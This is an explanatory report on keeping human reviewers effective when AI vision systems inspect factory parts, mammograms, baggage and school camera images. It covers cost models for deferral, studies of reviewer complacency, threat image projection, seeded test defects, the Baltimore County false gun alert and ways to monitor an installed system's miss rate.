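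In the factory, automatic action might mean scrapping every marked part. Suppose a careful examination takes 100 seconds and costs $1, a good part is worth $5, and an escaped defect costs $200. Scrapping all 495 good parts that the system marks costs $2,475 a shift. Having an inspector examine the 585 marked parts costs only $585, but each correct mark that the inspector dismisses adds $200. If d is the share of the 90 correct marks that the inspector dismisses, scrapping is cheaper when

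585 + 90 × d × 200 > 2,475

which is true when d exceeds 10.5%. An inspector who dismisses one correct mark in five therefore costs the factory more than scrapping every marked part would. One who dismisses one in fifty saves it money.

False alarms are harder to accept when they affect people. A University of California team tested AI on screening mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports that the software was almost always right when it cleared a woman, but would have recalled nearly twice as many women as radiologists did. The low recall rate for AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD depended on radiologists, who discussed all 3,162 examinations the software flagged and dismissed 2,301.

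### When the system should defer

Deferral means the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. It can send people the cleared parts about which the system is least certain, unlike a simple division between marked and cleared parts. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier baggage-inspection framework of this type, in which staff review a bag when the software is uncertain and the new images help retrain the software.

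The earlier standard for a worthwhile check also gives the point at which the system should defer. By that standard, a review pays when

p > k ÷ (c × L)

where, as before, p is the chance of a defect, c the reviewer's chance of finding it, L the loss if it escapes and k the cost of the review. With a $1 review and a $200 loss, the cut-off would be 0.5% for a perfect reviewer. It is 0.7% for a reviewer who catches 70% of defects and 1.7% for one who catches 30%.

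A rule that assumes a perfect reviewer therefore sends people cases where review costs more than it saves. If a part has a 1% chance of being defective, a $1 review saves $1.40 on average when the reviewer is attentive but only $0.60 when the reviewer catches 30% of defects. At a 0.6% chance, the review costs more than it saves with either reviewer.

Suppose that 500 of the cleared parts on the invented line have scores just below the system's threshold, and that 6 of the system's 10 misses are among them. Deferring all 500 to a reviewer costs $500. An attentive reviewer finds 4.2 of the defects on average and saves $840, for a net gain of $340. A complacent one finds 1.8 and saves $360, for a net loss of $140.

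The value of c also depends on which parts the system defers. In this example, 1.2% of the deferred parts are defective, compared with 0.1% of all cleared parts, which may help reviewers keep looking. Lowering the cut-off would add many good parts and few defective ones to the deferred parts, so defects would become rarer among them and reviewers might miss more. Deferred parts may also be harder to judge than average. A factory should therefore measure c on deferred parts instead of assuming that an inspector's usual hit rate applies.

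Dutch researchers tested deferral on 41,469 past mammography exams (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). Their software estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. When its uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested the system on the other half.

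The software rated its result as certain in 38% of examinations. Using its decisions for those examinations left the overall results almost unchanged, with 6.6 cancers found and 23.6 recalls per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 under standard double reading. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the certain examinations and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty rating helped identify cases where the software was less reliable. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result.

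These were simulated decisions on images from 2003 to 2018. When the software would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, she did not get the further tests that might have shown the software was right. The software would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, suggests that having radiologists review those decisions too might be more acceptable.

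The evidence from factories is much weaker. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues propose deferral for the Philips shavers described earlier. In their design, one program accepts any shaver in which it finds nothing unusual. A second program classifies the defects in the remaining shavers and passes uncertain cases to a person. If the first program overlooks a defect, the shaver never reaches the second program or a person, so deferral could not correct the most serious kind of miss.

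Sapoutzoglou and colleagues have not yet tested the complete process. In a test on 16 images of fingerprints and smudges, one version of the classifier got every answer right, and its measured uncertainty from lack of knowledge was zero. They attribute the zero to their method of measurement and the small test, not to the classifier knowing everything it needed. They did not report how many shavers the system would defer to a person, or whether those would be the ones it got wrong. The study therefore shows how a factory might build deferral, but it does not test whether deferral works.

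### Confident mistakes

Deferral relies on the system's estimate of p, so it fails when the system is confidently wrong. In the invented example, the other four missed defects are among the 8,915 cleared parts with low scores. If all four are hairline cracks of a kind absent from the training images, and the system gives each a 0.01% chance of being defective, no reasonable cut-off would send them to a reviewer.

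If a new supplier's material raises the number of such cracks from 4 to 40 a shift, reviewers still receive about 500 deferred parts with 6 defects among them, so they cannot detect the increase from the parts they review.

In one case from the Dutch study, the software gave a 52-year-old woman's mammogram a low score and classed the result as certain, so she would have gone home without a radiologist seeing her images. She had an in-situ cancer. Of the two radiologists who originally read the images, the first also found nothing, but the second flagged them.

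In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, the same questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using the model's and people's stated confidence to decide which questions to send to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

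People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have raised accuracy to almost 78%. Deferring to people based on the model's confidence gained only 0.4 percentage points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. The participants were recruited online and answered text questions, so deferring to a trained inspector looking for cracks might help more.

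### Why human and machine errors must differ

Two judges who make the same mistakes gain nothing by working together. A person can improve on the system only where the person is right and the system wrong, and the final decision has to follow the person in those cases. The change in accuracy compared with using the system alone is

gain = (a × x) − (b × y)

where x is the share of items that only the person gets right and y the share that only the system gets right. The final decision follows the person in a share a of the first group and a share b of the second.

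In Xu and colleagues' test, only people were right in 8.9% of cases, and only the model was right in about 28%. A rule that sent the same proportion of both groups to people would therefore lose about three right answers for each one it gained. To get more answers right than the model alone, the rule had to send people a share of the first group more than three times as large as their share of the second.

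Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

In ScreenTrustCAD, the software and the radiologists missed different cancers, so using both found more than using either alone. Of the 269 cancers found, both the software and at least one radiologist flagged 227, the software alone flagged 19, and only radiologists flagged 23. Finding the 19 that radiologists missed required 1,898 extra discussions and 87 extra recalls.

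Adding another reader helps less if the remaining cancers are hard for everyone to see. German screening found only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI compares well with individual radiologists but does not match screening programmes that use several readers.

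Experiments in which people work with AI don't typically show gains of this kind. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

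The screening results are consistent with this. In most experiments of this type, a person sees the AI's answer before deciding, and so can overrule good advice or accept bad advice. ScreenTrustCAD instead kept the first readings separate and gave disagreements to a panel. Its software and its pairs of radiologists were also about equally good at finding cancer, so each had something to contribute. The meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that adding a person always helps, especially once the system is clearly better than the person on ordinary cases.

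### When to remove the human check

The argument for removing a human check is strongest when people find few of the system's misses and often overrule its correct marks. The check then takes time, makes results worse and gives managers a false sense of safety. Even a harmless check takes up staff who could do more valuable work, which matters in screening programmes short of radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, using the software as the only first reader found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and cut recalls by 47%, which spared many healthy women a worrying wait.

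Dembrower and colleagues raise objections to using AI as the only first reader. Doctors would never see most mammograms, which raises questions about who is responsible for a missed cancer and how new radiologists would learn. The software would also have to take account of earlier images and current symptoms. RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

The strongest reply is that a trial is unlikely to include some kinds of failure. Dembrower and colleagues excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them, and they note the lack of quality-assurance procedures for detecting when changes in the images affect its performance. Average performance on ordinary cases is a poor guide to performance after a clinic installs a new machine or a factory changes its coating. A software fault can also affect every case of the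 same kind at once, while several human readers are less likely to start making the same new mistake on the same day.

A check can therefore be worth keeping as insurance even if it loses money on most days. On the invented line, an inspector who checks all the cleared parts and catches 70% of the system's misses finds 7 defects on a normal shift. The check costs about $940, as given earlier, so if an escaped defect costs $100, the factory loses about $240 on that shift.

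Now suppose a new coating makes the system miss 60 defects a shift. The same inspector finds 42 of them and saves $4,200, for a net gain of about $3,250. The check pays for itself if such failures affect more than about one shift in 15. If the factory corrected the system after the first bad shift, fewer failures would be enough to justify the check, because the inspector would also have prevented losses on later shifts.

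But if months of finding almost nothing have reduced the inspector's catch rate to 10%, the inspector finds only 6 of the 60 defects. The check then saves $600 and costs about $950, so it loses money even during the failure, unless those 6 defects prompt someone to investigate. Keeping a person as protection against rare failures therefore makes sense only if that person can still notice them.

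## Helping reviewers stay attentive and disagree

People who rarely see a system fail need help to keep noticing its failures. Employers can change what reviewers see on the screen, let them practise on known failures, limit how long they search, and make it easier for them to object. Much of the evidence on these measures comes from students doing tasks other than image inspection, and several experiments found no benefit.

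### Judging before seeing the system's answer

Inspectors who must record a verdict before seeing the system's have to search the part unaided, and they then have their own opinion to compare with the system's. Managers can also use these records to count how often inspectors changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the system's output.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people each answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice was right 78% of the time. People were right 65% of the time alone and 68% with the advice, so they would have done better by copying it every time. When the advice was wrong, they gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had given alone, or 46%. When the advice was right, they kept 281 of their 481 wrong answers.

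Committing to an answer first therefore did not stop people from following bad advice or rejecting good advice. It may still have reduced the influence of bad advice, but the experiment can't show this because no group saw the advice from the start.

Professionals who work with images may be less easily swayed. In an experiment by Rainey and colleagues, qualified radiographers also judged each X-ray before seeing the AI's output, and wrong output lowered their accuracy only slightly. That study had no comparison group either.

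The main drawback is time, because recording a verdict on all 10,000 parts on the invented line takes 28 hours of inspection per shift. A faster version would mix the 585 marked parts with every twentieth cleared part, about 471 of them, and hide the system's verdicts. Inspecting these 1,056 parts takes just under three hours at ten seconds each, and about 1 in 12 is defective. The inspector can't tell which parts were cleared, so can't skip them, and finds defects often enough to expect more. The system's marks then appear only where its verdict differs from the inspector's.

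Inspectors who expect marks may still search less carefully the first time. Scoring the first verdict separately would give them a reason to take it seriously.

### Showing the system's doubts

An uncertainty display should draw attention to the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. On the invented line, 500 of the cleared parts have scores just below the threshold, and 6 of the system's 10 misses are among them. If the screen labels those parts "uncertain", the inspector can search a group in which about one part in 83 is defective, compared with about one in 940 among all cleared parts. But the other four defective parts would have no label, and the inspector may search unlabelled parts even less than before.

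Experiments on showing people an aid's confidence have had mixed results. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with help from an aid that was right about 87% of the time. Half of them also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, but this did not make them follow the aid more appropriately or steer more safely.

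Chen and colleagues report that people gave more accurate answers when they saw the AI's confidence beside their own. Only 18 people used that display. They were answering each question for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers.

A confidence display is easy to add, but it can do harm if the values are wrong. A wrong verdict shown with near-certain confidence, like the one in the radiography experiment, would discourage a hesitant reviewer from objecting. A factory should therefore check that confidence is lower for the parts the system gets wrong before showing it to inspectors.

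In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) suggest another way for factory inspection systems to show uncertainty. When the system has low confidence, the screen could show similar parts that both the system and human inspectors have labelled. An inspector could compare the parts directly, which is easier than deciding what 62% confidence means. The proposal comes from workshops and interviews with manufacturers, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps inspectors find errors.

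### Explaining the system's answer

A heatmap colours the areas of an image that most affected the system's verdict. If the colour falls on a blue mat instead of the part, an inspector can see that the system has learned a shortcut. Heatmaps are less useful for finding defects the system missed. A crack that barely affected the score has little colour on it, so the map may draw the inspector's attention away from it.

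Explanations can help people use an unreliable system yet fail to protect them from a reliable system's errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 students and other volunteers made 120 choices between two uncrewed vehicles, with an aid recommending one each time. The aid was correct in 65% of trials for some people and 90% for others. Half of each group also saw how the aid had calculated its scores, including which hazards it had counted.

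With only the basic display, people using the 65% aid rejected more correct advice than people using the 90% aid. The detailed display removed that difference. But it did not make people with the 90% aid less likely to accept wrong advice, even though it showed the missing hazard or wrong number. People check a dependable aid less, so they may not read an explanation that would expose its mistake. An inspector has even less reason to read explanations for clearances that are right 99.9% of the time.

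Some explanations make people less accurate. Gegoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more detail lowered accuracy by making people more inclined to agree with the automation. In the meal-planning experiment, though, written explanations improved accuracy. Asking people for feedback or prompting them with questions made them reflect more but may have lowered their accuracy.

A short briefing on how a system works may be more useful than an explanation of every answer. Before another ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students which factors the aid considered. These students followed the aid more often and steered more safely than those in an earlier study. The researchers had also changed how the aid chose a direction, so the briefing may not explain the whole difference. An equivalent briefing for an inspector would list the defects and finishes in the training images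 and give examples of what the system tends to miss.

### Practising with failures

Seeing a system fail is more vivid for workers than being told that it can. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, *Misuse of automated decision aids*, 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. They still did not check all of it, so the training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

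This experiment was small and tested process control, whereas finding a hairline crack takes visual skill as well as a willingness to check. But preparation may also help with images, since the radiologists who overturned many false marks on mammograms had first received a summary of the software's common failures.

Training examples should include wrong clearances. If every practice failure is a false alarm, inspectors learn to doubt the system's marks, and the invented line's 495 false alarms a shift already give them reason to. The training takes a few hours and requires a collection of known errors. Its effect may fade as workers go back to seeing the system succeed, which is a reason to continue the practice during normal work.

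### Threat image projection

For decades, airports have had screeners practise detecting threats during normal work and have measured how well they do it. Threat image projection (TIP) adds prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other banned items to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. These are seeded test images, meaning images with a known target that an employer slips into normal work. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that airports typically add them to the X-rays of 1–4% of bags.

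At the European airport in the study, the threat image projection (TIP) software chose a threat from a library of about 1,000 images, which showed each item from four angles, and projected it onto a random place in the image of the bag. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the system immediately reported whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examined the bag again without the added image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. If it had not, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for explosives. When the screener let a projected threat through, the system recorded a miss.

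TIP makes targets less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats. The airport's average hit rate rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better searching and how much from screeners getting used to the images. Their study is therefore better evidence about TIP as a measure of performance than as a way to improve it.

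#### How many images a fair score needs

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because some seeded images are much harder than others. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is noise. If a set of images has reliability r, a set k times as large has a reliability of

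k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Four times as many images would thus raise reliability from 0.7 to 0.90. Buser and colleagues found that this formula fit their data well. They analysed about 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners and calculated how many each screener had to see in six months.

| Reliability | Use | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
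| 0.7 | Comparing groups or giving a first indication | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about individuals | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about individuals | 357 | 728 |

The required number doubled because most screeners had become good at finding the images. When nearly everyone scores above 90%, the scores no longer separate strong screeners from average ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images as the average score approaches 90%.

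By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than the 324 images needed for decisions about individuals, and none had seen 728. This matters because EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold. If the threshold is 70%, a screener who would find 80% of the images in the long run has about a 9% chance of failing by chance when tested on 20 images. With 100 images, the risk is below 1%.

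#### Whether the images resemble real threats

A screener's TIP hit rate helps predict how well they detect real threats, but it can overstate how many they find. Buser and colleagues compared TIP hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real banned items through the checkpoint. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had roughly 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. But screeners found only 79% of the items, less than their TIP hit rate, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats should not expect to find 90% of real ones.

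Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 seeded images from their own airport. After correcting for the mix of images in the sample, the researchers found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide it.

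Screeners found such faults in 65% of images with a threat projected among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a threat projected onto a bag. An airport could remove many poor images by projecting fewer threats onto trays. It could also use complete images of prepared bags, which experts can inspect beforehand. If the faults remain, screeners may learn to look for them instead of for threats.

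TIP can also lead screeners to dismiss real threats. A screener who has only ever seen projected bombs may take the message that nothing was projected to mean that the bag is safe, when it should mean that the suspicious object is really there. Covert tests remind screeners that a threat can be real. They also test hand searches, which TIP cannot do.

The TIP score in this study counted only hits, so a screener could raise it by rejecting more bags. The system had no usable record of false alarms. Prepared images of harmless bags would make it possible to measure false alarms as well as hits.

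### Seeding the errors the system makes

The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic explosives detection, so screeners had to find every projected threat without a mark to guide them. Seeding works differently once a vision system marks images. If a factory puts 100 known defects through the invented system, the system marks 90 of them, and only 10 test whether the inspector can find an unmarked defect. An inspector who confirms 95% of the marked defects but finds only 30% of the unmarked ones still scores 88.5% overall, so a good overall score doesn't show that the inspector catches the system's misses.

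The factory should therefore mix images of defects that the system has cleared into the reviewers' work, and display them exactly like any other cleared part. It can collect these images from customer returns and past checks, or run unusual defects through the system and keep the ones it clears. Experienced inspectors should first confirm that the defect is visible in each image, because reviewers can't learn from missing something the image doesn't show.

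Suppose the inspector reviews every twentieth cleared part, or about 471 a shift, and the factory adds 10 seeded misses each shift. About 1 in 46 of the parts the inspector sees is then defective, instead of 1 in 940. Inspecting the 10 extra parts takes less than two minutes. After ten shifts, the factory has 100 results from which to estimate c, the share of the system's misses that the inspector catches. If the inspector caught 30 of the 100, the true share is probably between about 21% and 40%.

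Collecting new examples accounts for most of the cost. With only 100 examples, each would reappear every ten shifts, and inspectors would begin to recognise them. If inspectors handle real parts instead of images, each seeded part also needs a hidden code, so that staff can find any that the inspector passes and remove it before it reaches a customer.

Some seeded parts should have a mark on a harmless scratch and a real crack elsewhere, to test whether the inspector keeps searching after dealing with the mark. The factory should also include good parts and record how many the inspector rejects, since a suspicious inspector can find more seeded defects by rejecting more parts.

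Seeded misses make the system look worse than it is, so managers should tell inspectors how often they add such misses. Seeding also cannot prepare inspectors for a defect that neither they nor the engineers have thought of, but it may keep them searching parts the system has cleared, which gives them some chance of noticing such a defect.

### Accountability, breaks and workload

TIP makes screeners individually accountable because each logs in under a personal ID, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. In theory, this accountability should reduce social loafing. Measuring each person's results may work better than reminding people that they are responsible. In the circuit-board experiment, the students who worked with a robot felt just as responsible but overlooked more defects.

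People work towards whatever their employer measures. An inspector judged on parts per hour scores lower for searching parts the vision system has cleared. If the score counts only seeded defects found, inspectors can raise it by rejecting more parts, including good ones. Employers should measure misses and false alarms together, over enough images to give reliable rates, and use the results first to offer training. The airport data can't show how much accountability itself helped, because every screener knew about the monitoring.

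Airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study rotated between four positions, usually about every 20 minutes, and could also take a break after searching X-rays. Rotation limits the time anyone spends searching for rare targets and keeps the work varied, but it requires enough staff trained in every position. The study did not compare intervals, so 20 minutes may not be the best. A factory could try the same interval for reviewing cleared parts. The 471 parts in the sample would fill four turns of about 20 minutes, spread over the shift.

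Breaks can't compensate for an impossible workload. Suppose a careful examination of a marked part takes 100 seconds, as in the earlier cost example. The invented system marks 585 parts each shift, so examining them all would take more than 16 hours. One inspector on an eight-hour shift has 49 seconds for each marked part, even if they check no cleared parts. The factory has to add a second inspector, reduce the number of marks or accept a less thorough check. Asking the inspector to be more vigilant wouldn't reduce the time these checks need. Haste can also make people rely more on the software, as it did slightly in the tumour-cell experiment.

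### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

An attentive reviewer may see an error and still let it pass, because disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. The reviewer has to gather evidence and often has to write down a reason. If the software lets reviewers accept a verdict with one click but requires a form to reject it, people in a hurry will accept more wrong verdicts. Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort.

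Reviewers also need the original image at full size, without marks covering it, and the surrounding view or earlier frames where those matter. A cropped picture of the marked area can't show a defect elsewhere. Oppermann and colleagues propose a screen with the image in the centre, and the system's result and uncertainty beside it. Inspectors can correct the result and add notes, and a timeline shows their corrections. If most corrections concern glossy parts, engineers learn that the system is failing on those parts.

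A correction achieves little if the faulty part has already moved on, so reviewers need the authority to hold an item or stop the work. Using that authority can be expensive, as the cost of a halted line at the GE Appliances plant shows. An inspector without clear permission may decide that an uncertain objection isn't worth risking a reprimand.

A reviewer can be right to object even when the objection will probably prove unnecessary. In a hypothetical factory, a two-minute halt costs $800 and a faulty batch that reaches customers costs $20,000, so the inspector should stop the line whenever the chance of a faulty batch exceeds 4%. If the chance is 5%, an average of 19 out of 20 halts will find nothing wrong, but the 20 halts together will still save the factory money. If a manager counts those 19 as mistakes, inspectors will learn not to object.

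Managers should judge an override by what the reviewer could see at the time, not by how it turned out. They can still correct someone who overrides the system carelessly. Everyone involved also needs to know who makes the final decision, how that decision reaches the people who act on it, and whom to call if they disagree with it.

### The Baltimore County alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn surrounded four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A vision system made by Omnilert had mistaken a 16-year-old's bag of crisps for a gun. The reviewers had already caught the error, but police came anyway.

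Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert to search images from its security cameras for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. Trained staff in the school safety department review each alert, either validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

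Most of the times in this table come from that update. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police officer who worked with the schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
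| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatched officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived |

Omnilert's staff had also looked at the image before the alert went out. *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that a company spokesperson told CBS News the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. The lawsuit says the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. So the three local reviewers overruled both the software and a person who had agreed with it, and did so within two minutes.

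The principal confirmed in a letter to the school community that she had contacted the resource officer, but there is a dispute over what she knew. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reports the findings. The alert and its cancellation went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message on her phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

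The students' lawsuit instead alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims.

The three reviewers rejected the alert, but this did not prevent the police response because the principal had not seen the cancellation, still had access to the original alert, and could start a police response by another route. Her mistake may look like automation bias, since she passed on a wrong alert after looking at the image herself. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students claims more broadly that people let AI replace their judgement, but that does not describe the reviewers.

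The warning also sounded more certain as it was passed on. Omnilert sent an image for people to check, but by the time the first officer arrived, police were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who knew that the report came from a camera alert that three people had cancelled would have had good reason to approach differently.

After the incident, the district told administrators to take concerns directly to its executive directors and added reminders to its annual training. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Investigators could not confirm that the original training had reached everyone, because the district supplied no attendance records.

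Changes to the software and the call procedure would depend less on memory. The software could display "cancelled" across the image when someone opens a cancelled alert, and the officer who takes a call could check the alert's status before sending anyone. Sending each alert to fewer people would also help. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26%.

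Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Taken literally, that rule would leave no way to correct reviewers who cancelled an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees something the reviewers missed needs to be able to reach them at once, and they need to be able to reopen the alert. According to the inspector general, the principal tried to contact safety staff that evening, so the district also has to make sure someone answers after hours.

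## Checking an installed system and assigning responsibility

Even attentive reviewers let more errors through if the vision system gets worse and nobody notices. Employers therefore have to test the system itself, first on their own products and then throughout its use. They also have to decide who must act when the system does poorly on a test.

### The trial before use

A supplier's test score describes performance on the supplier's images. To learn how the system performs locally, the factory can run it with its own cameras and lighting while inspectors work as before, without seeing its verdicts. This trial should start once the system is fully set up, which can take weeks. EU-OSHA's *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health* describes software that uses security cameras to detect hazards such as speeding forklifts. On average, it begins to detect events four to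 five weeks after a site switches it on.

The factory should hold the trial before it signs a final contract or reassigns its inspectors. Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues (2022) note in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* that the risks of AI often become apparent only during testing and roll-out, when it may be too late or too expensive to change direction. They cite a McKinsey survey in which 19% of businesses recognised AI as a risk to physical safety, and 15% were working to reduce that risk.

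The factory should break down the results by product and camera and, if the system examines people, by group. This requires many more defects than an overall score does. If the trial includes 300 defects spread evenly across ten products, each product has only 30, too few to rule out a miss rate of 10%. The factory could collect more examples from the products where a miss would do the most harm. If it compares 20 groups, one may look unusually bad by chance, so it should retest that group on new images before drawing conclusions.

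### Why marks do not reveal misses

Inspectors examine the marked parts anyway, so managers may be tempted to judge the system by those results. But two production lines can have identical marks and very different miss rates:

| Invented example, one shift | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts marked | 90 | 90 |
| Good parts marked | 495 | 495 |
| Defective parts cleared | 10 | 94 |
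| Hit rate | 90% | 49% |

On both lines, an inspector who checks every mark finds that 15% of them are correct. The lines differ only in their cleared parts, so someone has to open some of those parts to tell the lines apart.

Suppose an inspector opens 300 randomly chosen cleared parts and finds no defects. If a share p of all the cleared parts is defective, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

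The chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper limit, because a higher defect rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. For any large random sample of n parts with no defects, the limit is about 3 ÷ n, the rule used earlier.

A limit of 1% still allows for 94 hidden defects among the 9,415 cleared parts, more than the 90 the system caught. The clean sample favours line A, where it would occur about 72% of the time, but doesn't rule out line B.

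The calculation also assumes that the inspector overlooks nothing. If the inspector catches a share c of the defects in the opened parts, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (n × c). The clean sample is then consistent with up to 135 hidden defects if c is 70%, and up to 314 if c is 30%. A complacent inspector's clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

Larger samples help, but they take time. If the inspector reopens every twentieth cleared part for 20 shifts, the sample contains about as many parts as the system clears in one shift. A perfect inspector would find about 10 defects in it. Allowing for chance, finding 10 would mean the system misses between 5 and 18 defects a shift, a hit rate of between 83% and 95%. The checks take about 26 hours in total, and the system could get worse before they are finished.

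### Finding misses with fewer checks

Targeted sampling concentrates on the cleared parts most likely to be defective, such as those with a new finish or a score just below the threshold. In the earlier example, 500 cleared parts score just below the threshold, and 6 of them are defective. A random sample of the same size would contain only about one defect every two shifts.

The factory can't treat a targeted sample as if it were random. It has to estimate the misses in each group and add them up:

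estimated misses = Σ N(g) × d(g) ÷ n(g)

where N(g) is the number of cleared parts in group g, n(g) the number the inspector opens and d(g) the number found defective. Suppose a perfect inspector opens all 500 parts near the threshold and every twentieth of the other 8,915. The first group yields 6 defects a shift and the second an average of 0.2, so the estimate is 6 + (20 × 0.2), or 10 misses. If the factory pooled the two samples and applied their combined defect rate to all the cleared parts, it would get 62. If it opened only the parts near the threshold, it would never find the other four defects, however many shifts it checked.

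Tests on known defects are a more efficient way to measure the software's miss rate. If the factory puts 300 defective parts through the system and it marks them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is again 1%, but this time it is 1% of defects. The limit is therefore about 1 miss a shift, compared with 94 when the factory checks 300 cleared parts and finds no defects. The difference arises because the system could miss any part in the known-defect test, whereas only about 1 cleared part in 940 contains a defect.

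The known defects have to resemble those the line produces. If the factory collects them from parts the system has marked, the system will probably find nearly all of them again. Customer returns and defects that inspectors found independently make a fairer test. No collection can include a type of defect that nobody has discovered, so the factory still needs to open some cleared parts at random.

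Independent re-inspection can give an estimate of the hit rate even if the inspector misses some defects. The inspector judges a random batch of all parts without seeing the system's verdicts, and the factory then counts how many of the defects found the system had also marked. If the batch contains 100 defects and the inspector finds 70, of which the system had marked 63, the estimated hit rate is 63 out of 70, or 90%.

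This works only if the person and the system don't tend to miss the same defects. Suppose instead that all 10 of the system's misses are hairline cracks and that the inspector finds only 3 of them. The system has then marked 67 of the inspector's 70 finds, so its estimated hit rate is 96%. A different inspection method, such as cutting some parts open, could reveal cracks that both missed.

### Checks during use

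Because it takes weeks to measure misses, the factory should also monitor signs that the images have changed, such as the brightness, the scores and the number of marks. The number of marks alone is a poor guide. On the invented line, the change to more glossy parts lowered it by only 15 a shift, while chance alone can change it by about 40 in either direction from one shift to the next. A record of which products were on the line would have shown the change immediately. The factory should run a new test whenever there is a new supplier, finish, lamp or camera, even if the number of marks looks normal.

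A log of overrides helps engineers find patterns in the system's errors. For each override, it should include the image, the system's verdict and score, the software version, the inspector's verdict and, because the inspector may have been wrong, the result of any later examination. The log should also include near misses, meaning defects that the system missed but someone caught before they did harm.

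An empty log doesn't prove the system is reliable. Cebulla and colleagues warn that employees may be afraid to contradict a machine. If random checks keep finding missed defects while the log remains empty, managers should find out whether inspectors have the time and permission to object.

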